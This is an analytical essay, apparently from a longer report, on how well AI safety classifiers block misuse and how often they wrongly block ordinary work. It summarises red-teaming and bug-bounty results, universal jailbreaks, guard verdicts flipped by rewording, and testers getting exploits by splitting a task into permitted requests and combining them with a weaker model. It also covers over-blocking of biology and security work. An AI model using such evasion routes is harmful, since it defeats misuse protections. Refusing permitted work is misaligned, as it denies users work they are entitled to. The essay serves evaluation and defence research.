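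The overall figure of 36% says little about ordinary use, because it depends on the mix of subjects:

overall block rate = sum over all subjects of (share of questions × block rate)

The test gave every subject an equal share of the questions. Suppose instead that 2% of a user's questions are about school biology, 1% about college chemistry and 1% about medicine, and that the rest are about subjects in which the classifier blocked nothing. At the rates in the table, the classifier would block about 3% of all the user's questions.

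The test also used an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the biology rules in August, and Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Larger independent tests

Several organisations that compare AI models ran much larger sets on Fable 5 at about the same time. They wanted to measure the model's ability, but had to count the classifier's interventions to make sense of their scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, collects their results:

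| Test | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI's scores also allow an estimate of how often Fable 5's classifier blocks science questions in general. Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that the classifier blocked, then recalculated the scores with every block counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference consists of questions that the classifier blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifier must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set. The same recalculation lowered the score on Vals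 AI's overall index by only 0.22 points. These results support the small exam test's main finding, that the blocks were concentrated in a few sciences, and are far better evidence for it than the exam test itself.

On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If every task counts equally, these rates imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The reported share is 35%, which probably comes from a different way of counting.

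Refusal rates on cybersecurity tests vary widely, and differences in the tasks probably explain most of the variation. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly every question, but the exam test found none on 15 questions, and Endor Labs, a software security company, saw none on 200 coding tasks. The exam questions cover concepts. Endor Labs' tasks use code that once needed a security fix, but the company doesn't tell the model this and asks it only to follow good security practice. Neither set includes the offensive work that Anthropic's rules are mainly meant to stop. A tester could therefore get a block rate near 0% or near 100% from the same classifier by choosing different "cybersecurity" questions.

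The cyber classifiers have also interrupted work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU programming. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own scores on it were 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards.

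paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. But if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.1 is only 1.8 standard errors. That falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence, because the company attributes the gap to tasks on which the cyber safeguards intervened. It adds that the test used an earlier, less precise version of them, so the released model may lose fewer points.

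Outsiders can't always run their best tests on a commercial model. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, therefore declined to expose its private questions. This was reasonable, since a private test loses much of its value once a developer has a copy.

### Guard models and other people's categories

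Researchers can run open guard models on their own computers, so there are many more tests of these than of Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers. Most of these tests involve models and datasets with incompatible rules. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model and tests it on public datasets, warns that category-by-category comparisons are unreliable because datasets and models define their categories so differently.

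To compare guard models with different label sets, researchers usually reduce every label to "safe" or "unsafe", as *UniGuard* (2026) does. This counts differences in policy as errors. If a test set has 15 equally common categories of unsafe text and a guard model's rules cover 12 of them, the model's recall would be only 80% even if it applied its rules perfectly.

Another solution is to relabel all the datasets with a single set of categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 samples from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo and sorts them into 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled the disputed cases. Relabeling removes contradictions between the datasets, but GuardZoo's categories can still conflict with a developer's own rules.

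About a third of GuardZoo's samples come from datasets published in 2023, so guard models may have seen some of them in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that familiarity with public tests is a serious problem. Every guard model it tested did worse on new prompts than on public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. The model with the largest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. The models could have memorised the public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

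Guard models can do badly on new kinds of text as well as on new categories. *AgentDoG* (2026) tests them on records of AI agents using tools over many steps. General-purpose models did much better than the existing guard models, and one guard model, Google's ShieldGemma, had a recall below 10%. The paper suggests that many guard models were trained on single prompts and short conversations, which don't prepare them for long records of actions. A developer who chose a guard model for an agent by its score on chat messages could therefore be badly misled.

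### Rewording

A test set usually contains one wording of each request or reply, although users and models could express it in many ways. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how much wording affects the verdicts of six open guard models. They used a language model to rephrase replies, kept the versions it judged to have the same meaning, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

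They counted a reply as unstable if at least one rephrasing moved it across the line between safe and unsafe. Each guard model gives a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the researchers grouped the replies by their original scores:

| Guard model | Unstable, originally scored 0–0.25 | Unstable, originally scored 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% |
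| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% |

Rewording a reply often changed a guard model's label when the model had confidently labeled the reply unsafe, but almost never when it had confidently labeled it safe. This is worse for safety than the reverse, because a harmful reply could get through in slightly different words.

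The high percentages need some caution. Several are round fractions such as a half or three quarters, which suggests that few replies had very low scores to begin with. Each additional rephrasing also makes a reply more likely to be counted, since a single change of verdict is enough. Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies, so their results don't show how an input classifier would treat different wordings of a request.

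They then trained the guard models to give all versions of a reply similar scores. This cut average instability from 44.5% to 24.7% in the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% in the larger Granite Guardian, and slightly raised their accuracy on another test set. In styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk, both models changed fewer of their "unsafe" verdicts than before but more of their "safe" ones. For Granite Guardian, the share of unstable "safe" verdicts rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

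### Less-used languages

Most guard models had no special training in languages other than English, according to *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025). Few labelled examples exist in less-used languages. To work around this, *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a guard model on machine-translated examples in 13 widely used ones. This takes much less work than collecting data in every language, but it relies on what the model learns in those 13 carrying over to the other 87.

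Anthropic tests its models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. It runs these tests without the classifiers, so they measure trained refusal. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Anthropic publishes one figure for all seven languages, which could hide large differences between them. If each language had the same number of requests, the 5.33% failure rate could mean about 5% in every language, or about 37% in one and none in the others.

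Scores on these sets also change when Anthropic revises the sets. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of the harmful requests on Claude.ai, slightly fewer than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The September card gives Fable 5 a score of 99.54%, higher than both. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations, but the other two models' scores on Claude.ai didn't change. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable within one card than across cards, though even within one card a gap of a percentage point may not reflect a real difference.

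Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the reasons why a model might fail in a particular language. They too studied trained refusal, but their method would also suit classifiers. They put 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models under various settings, and repeated every prompt ten times. They then fitted this formula:

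P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

σ turns a number into a probability, as in the formula for Anthropic's probe. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- τ is any further difficulty of this particular prompt in this language.
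- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

A simple failure rate combines failures that have different causes. If a model fails a Swahili prompt, the cause may be a general weakness in the model, a weakness in Swahili, or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues found some severe mistranslations in the public set they used, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. A mistranslated prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful, in which case its label is wrong.

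Some models were less safe in less-used languages, as is usually expected, but 22 of the 61 combinations of model and settings did worst in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The pattern therefore depends on the developer, and a score in English can overstate or understate a model's safety in other languages. Replies in less-used languages also varied more when the researchers repeated a prompt, so testing each prompt only once is less reliable in those languages.

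### Proportions, missing requests and second attempts

Papers on guard models, including *UniGuard*, often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Like precision, F1 depends on how common harmful requests are. The invented classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would have an F1 of 97.4% on a set that is half harmful, but only 3.7% on traffic with 10 harmful requests in a million. A developer that knows the real proportion can correct for this, but can't get that proportion from a fixed set.

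A fixed set can't include requests that nobody has thought of or sent. Sampling real traffic helps, because users think of things that test writers don't, but past traffic is a poor guide to a new model's abilities. If Fable 5.1 can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, few people will have asked Opus 4.8 for it, and even fewer will have kept trying after a useless answer.

Fixed sets also leave out what people do after a block. A student whose question about giraffes is blocked may reword it and get an answer, so the block rate can overstate how many honest users go without help. Attackers also try again. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each block, and a skilled attacker may need far fewer than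 100.

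## What expert testers found

A fixed list of prompts can't simulate attackers who learn from each block, so developers also invite people to attack their systems, a practice called red teaming. The testers receive forbidden questions or tasks and try to get the model to help with them. In a bug bounty, the developer pays those who succeed. Red teaming gives the best public evidence of how much work it takes to get past a classifier, but the results depend heavily on who the testers were, how long they had and what counted as success.

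### Anthropic's first trials

Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted about 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the low end of that range.

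An answer passed if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Nobody got passing answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 submitted reports passed on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with over 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result noticeably.

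The scores may overstate how dangerous even the passing answers were. Sharma and colleagues found that in the most successful reports, testers often earned points through very long answers or by asking a milder question than the original. The automated grader had trouble distinguishing usable instructions from general knowledge of the same subject.

The number of failed attempts makes the classifier look stronger than it was. On a sample of the testers' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a passing answer only about 16% of the time, so most of these prompts would have failed without any classifier.

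The classifier in this trial was an early prototype that refused about 44% of traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The trial shows that a very strict classifier can withstand thousands of hours of testing, but it is much weaker evidence about one that people could use. Anthropic's headline result for its first classifiers, a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, comes from testing a later system with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, so no single classifier achieved both results.

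Sharma and colleagues also estimated how useful partial success would be to an attacker. Because the best participant got six answers out of ten, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. An attacker who needed detailed answers for all ten steps of a process would then have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a method that works on one step will often work on the next, so the model can only serve as an illustration, which is how the researchers present it.

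### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats.

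Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

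These are good reasons not to treat the week's results as a forecast. But all the complete successes came at the end, so a longer challenge would probably have produced more. A developer also has to notice weaknesses before fixing them, which is harder outside a challenge because real attackers don't submit their successes for a prize.

### One finding in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar trials on four classifier designs, with eight questions and rewards of up to $35,000. They counted a method as high-risk if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

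| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The rate of high-risk findings was

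1 ÷ 198,000 ≈ 0.005 per thousand attempts.

A single finding is very little to base a rate on. If attempts were independent, the number of findings would follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The 95% upper limit is then the expected number of findings, μ, at which testers would find one or none only 5% of the time:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05, so μ ≈ 4.74.

Dividing 4.74 by 198,000 gives about 0.024 per thousand, nearly five times the measured rate.

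That limit is higher than the measured rate for the oldest design, so the newest design could be just as easy to get past. If it were, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the two designs' 14 combined findings. Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence of progress, with 8 findings in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. This comparison is still rough, because the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions between trials.

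All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but testers change their approach after each block, so thousands of attempts may be variations on one idea. At a rate of one high-risk finding in 198,000 attempts, an attacker would seem to need about 200,000, but the tester who made that finding sent only some of those attempts and took 30 hours. Anyone who reuses the method has a far better chance than one in 198,000.

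It may make more sense to count testers than attempts, because that better estimates how likely a determined person is to get through, which is what a developer needs to know. If 100 people had sent the 198,000 attempts and one of them succeeded, the success rate per tester would be 1%, with an upper limit of about 4.7%. That is much less reassuring than the rate per attempt.

Counting hours also gives a more useful figure. With one finding in 1,736 hours, the upper limit on the rate is one in about 366 hours, which a team of ten could work in less than a week. Hours aren't independent either, and an expert's hour counts for much more than a beginner's, but sending the same idea a thousand times doesn't lower this estimate.

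The testers' skill may matter more than any of these choices. In the bounty for the system that runs a small classifier followed by a larger one, no jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A low success rate among bounty participants is therefore poor evidence of what the most capable attackers can do.

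Disguising a request to get it past a classifier can make the model's answers much worse, as it did with Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions. This should hinder novices most. Sharma and colleagues argue that novices need reliably accurate answers because they usually can't check scientific claims themselves. An expert could discard the wrong answers and use the rest.

### Tests of Fable 5

The trials described so far tested written answers. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic also tested whether people could get the model to carry out cyberattacks in test environments, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed, the cause would most likely be the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

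Anthropic reports the following results in its system card. Gray Swan, which co-ran the bounties, organises red-teaming competitions. The other organisations in the table, apart from the AI Security Institute, are outside testers that worked with Anthropic.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one simpler task |
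| Gray Swan's private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt its main method to the launch safeguards | An exploit for a Firefox vulnerability, and successes on several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Not stated | No completed task, but inconsistent blocking of borderline dual-use requests |
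| AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The public bounty has by far the most attempts, but Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both. The private bounty used Fable 5 itself but was short and had few attempts.

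The AI Security Institute tried manual and automated jailbreaking, and cybersecurity experts also probed the safeguards. Within hours, the institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, an extended version sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but it did not work reliably on long tasks.

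Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They didn't do so for single questions, but they had so far held up for complete attacks, though the Institute was still working on its method when Fable 5 came out. The Institute described its findings as interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the time taken, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

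In an automated test of Fable 5 and two older Claude models, Anthropic gave an attacking model up to 400 turns per task and let it go back and try again after a block. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same, the results are good evidence that the new safeguards were much harder to get past than the old ones. They don't show how well the new safeguards would hold up against a better attacker.

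Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying to apply the AI Security Institute's automated method from February. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is mildly encouraging because the method had worked on the best-defended systems a few months earlier, though its inventors might have got further.

### Eleven candidate breaks in Fable 5.1

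For Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and described them as follows:

| What happened | Sessions |
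|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 found and fixed the vulnerability, which the policy allows | 1 |
| Testers split the work into requests that the policy allows, but got no working exploit | 6 |
| Testers split the work in the same way and got a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model | 4 |

In the ten sessions where testers split up the work, they never revealed the target or the overall objective to Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective.

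The classifier handled each individual request correctly. The policy allows people to ask for a bug fix or an explanation of a type of vulnerability, so blocking those requests would have been a mistake. Training the classifier to apply the same rules more accurately would not have stopped these sessions. Anthropic also could not simply forbid such requests, because that would block people who need the answers for defence, as the composition argument implies.

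In three of the four successful sessions, the weaker model put the exploit together from generic material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. Even a classifier that tracked every request to Fable 5.1 would have processed only that material. It therefore seems fairer to call these three sessions a limit of the rules, and of what a classifier on one model can observe, than a failure to enforce the rules. One could object that Anthropic's rules forbid exploit development, and that this covers the whole project even when someone divides it into innocent-looking requests, which is a reasonable way to describe what Anthropic wants to prevent.

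The fourth session, which involved the 2021 flaw Log4Shell, is less clear. Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them, so the classifier had a chance to judge the parts together. If the script was recognisable as an attack, the classifier should have stopped it. But the second model had written the component that aimed the attack at the target, so the rest may still have looked harmless.

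How much help Fable 5.1 gave matters more than which label is right. Anthropic notes that the second model supplied the critical steps in every successful session, and expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, these breaks added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Giving the weaker model the same tasks alone would test this, but Anthropic offers only its expectation. Anthropic also wrote the policy and decided that the requests complied with it. It was still right to publish the sessions, because readers can disagree with the classification.

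Two other outside tests of Fable 5.1 found less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got no output that it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on many red-teaming strategies. On 24 files of vulnerable code, the attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, but not to write a working exploit. The policy allows both identifying and demonstrating flaws.

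Gray Swan's attacker also tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on none of the harmful ones and two of the dual-use ones. If the harmful questions were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its success rate for harmful questions would be about 3%. That is a strong result against this attacker, though a person with more time might do better.

### The AI Security Institute's results across developers

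Most of the results above come from Anthropic's own publications, but the AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

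The best-known sign of progress in the same publication is a comparison of two models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked on biological misuse requests. For the later model, the team needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The Institute gives the increase in time as about 40-fold.

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording is too broad, because the figure compares only two models in one of the best-defended subjects. The figure also rests on a small sample of one attack per model, and a lucky guess could have made either search much shorter.

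The AI Security Institute also found that protection varied widely by type of misuse and by developer. On one model, testers took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes to find one for another kind of misuse. Finding one for biological misuse took at least ten times as long on one developer's recent model as on another's. Models also answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories the safeguards were meant to cover. A figure for how long a model's safeguards last is therefore misleading without the type of misuse it applies to.

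The Institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how hard it is to misuse. In data from a public red-teaming competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute thinks the developer's effort in building and testing safeguards matters much more. This supports the case for classifiers, since it suggests that protection doesn't improve just because models become more capable.

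The Institute's testers often have advantages that criminals lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the model without certain safeguards. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored for misuse, and it switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. Attackers without this access would probably need longer, but they can keep trying for months, while official testers often have only days before a release.

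In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's team still needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It also reported that another AI system, whose name the newspaper withheld, gave the team instructions for making a lethal mixture after first refusing. The article doesn't show whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal, so this case is weaker evidence about classifiers than about safeguards as a whole.

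OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card discloses that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, including exploit development, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Disguises made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science, but a developer can't count on every jailbreak to weaken the model.

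OpenAI reproduced the attacks on GPT-5.6 and took measures against them before release, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. It attributes this partly to new training methods, so the improvement is not evidence about the classifiers alone. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer worked, which is necessary but can't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

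## What data from deployed systems show

Most people who trigger a refusal classifier aren't testing it. They are trying to get some work done, and only real traffic can show how often the classifier interrupts them. Developers have published few such figures, and nearly all of them come from Anthropic:

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Conversations on Claude.ai |
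| Their successor, December 2025 | 0.05% refused | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Fewer than 5% had a fallback | Sessions |
| Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, June 2026 | About 0.03% affected | All traffic |
| Fable 5's new biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |

Because the units differ, a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a stricter classifier. A session usually contains several requests, and a single block is enough for the whole session to count. If each of n requests has an independent chance r of a block, the share of sessions with at least one block is

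1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

A classifier that blocks 0.05% of requests would therefore interrupt about 1% of sessions that are 20 requests long. A fallback in 5% of such sessions would mean a block on about 0.26% of requests. If sessions were that long, Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked requests up to five times as often as Sonnet 4.5's, rather than a hundred times as often, which is the ratio of the raw percentages. The conversion is even rougher in practice because blocks cluster in certain sessions.

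### How much the second generation improved

Sharma and colleagues tested the first classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because that number is so small, the true rise could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor on a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier normally scores real requests without changing what users receive. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's figure of 0.38%.

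The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a sample of conversations and the second counts queries. If every conversation had ten queries and blocks were independent, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations, which is more than 0.38%. However, the first figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the successor also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and so has more to block.

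Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, with rules for all four kinds of weapon, and report that it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower. The two designs in between refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needs much less compute and is harder to get past.

All these figures include correct refusals as well as mistakes. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused. It is still an upper limit on the proportion of queries wrongly refused.

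### Low averages and blocked professions

Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted by Interconnects, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Since the figure appeared on launch day, it presumably describes use before the public release, by users who may not have been typical.

Yet Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 1% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, and that 2% of other sessions do. The overall share is then

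0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 3%,

which fits the published figure easily, although a biologist could hardly use the model for work at all.

Anthropic expected the safeguard on AI development to affect even less traffic, about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (system card, quoted by Willison, 2026). If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their requests. AI developers may well send more than average, but if they sent ten times as much, the safeguard would still affect at least 3% of their requests, a hundred times the share for all traffic.

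The first Constitutional Classifiers had a milder version of this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. The overall rates alone don't show either effect.

### Complaints from biologists and security workers

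Users began complaining about Fable 5 almost as soon as it came out. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass'*, reported that the model might refuse a question from a third-grader's biology homework. Users also paid for such refusals, because blocked prompts still used tokens, and the model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.

In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon in the programming language Rust. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. The classifier immediately flagged his long description of the task, which included instructions for implementation and testing. Earlier Claude models had already helped him convert several of his lab's other programs. Translating a program between languages is a software task, so the classifier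 was probably reacting to the biology in his description.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that blocks also stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task. This can be far more disruptive than a refused question, because the user may have to work out which parts of the task the model had finished.

Security workers have similar complaints about OpenAI. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, points to dozens of false positives that users had reported on the public software repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), he lists some of the work that set off the classifier:

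- reviewing how a system stores its passwords and keys;
- assessing a known vulnerability in a component that a program depends on;
- writing a fuzz harness, which feeds a program unusual input to see whether it crashes.

All three are routine defensive tasks, although attackers also use fuzzing. Some flags only slowed the replies, while the worst stopped the task.

These reports don't show how often requests get blocked, because dozens of complaints could come from a thousand users or from ten million, and people who had no trouble rarely write about it. The reports are better evidence of which kinds of work get blocked, which can't be learned from overall rates.

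OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often these blocks occur. When it introduced rerouting for suspicious cyber requests, it expected the change to affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, some of them from production. This comparison can't give a rate for ordinary use because it is relative and the requests were chosen for their difficulty. Google doesn't appear to have published a rate for Gemini either.

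### Anthropic's defence and the August rewrite

Anthropic defends its very broad biology classifier by saying that it let everyone else use Fable 5 while researchers worked on a more precise one, and that waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The dates are consistent with this, since the narrower classifier arrived on August 6, just over eight weeks after the launch, and the model was offline for nearly three of those weeks because of US export controls.

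The defence is fairly convincing even from a biologist's point of view. If Anthropic had held the model back, Patro would have been using Opus 4.8, the same model the system offered to send his blocked request to. He lost some time, but not access to anything he had before. Still, the argument justifies broad blocking only temporarily, and it doesn't show that the classifier had to be broad enough to block a software conversion.

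If the launch classifier had blocked all biology requests, about 15% of them would still fall back after the 85% cut in August. The new exceptions are mainly for everyday and clinical questions, so other kinds of questions would make up a disproportionate share of that 15%. In the most extreme case, Fable 5 might now answer every biology request from patients, students and doctors, who send 85 of every 100, and none of the other 15, which come from professional researchers.

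People's reactions to being blocked also distort figures from live traffic. If biologists stop using a model because it blocks them, its biology fallbacks decline even though the classifier hasn't changed. Measuring improvement on a fixed sample of requests avoids this problem.

By September, Anthropic listed biology, distillation and AI development as the three categories with its lowest false-positive rates. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges for requests that classifiers in these categories block before the model has written anything. Early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, are free. If Anthropic doesn't count intended blocks as false positives, the rate in biology could be low even if the classifier blocks virologists almost completely. Anthropic could then charge a virologist with a harmless project for a refusal that it doesn't count as an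 error.

### Blocks the user did not cause

Classifiers sometimes react to an uploaded file or a search result rather than the user's own words, which leaves some users unable to work out what caused a block. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5 fell back during the first turn in Claude Code for Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. A coding tool may load project files or saved notes before the user types anything, so biology in a disease modeller's files could have triggered the block, though there may have been another cause.

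The text that triggered a block usually stays in the conversation, so if a user switches back to Fable 5, a harmless follow-up question may be blocked too. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before they retry.

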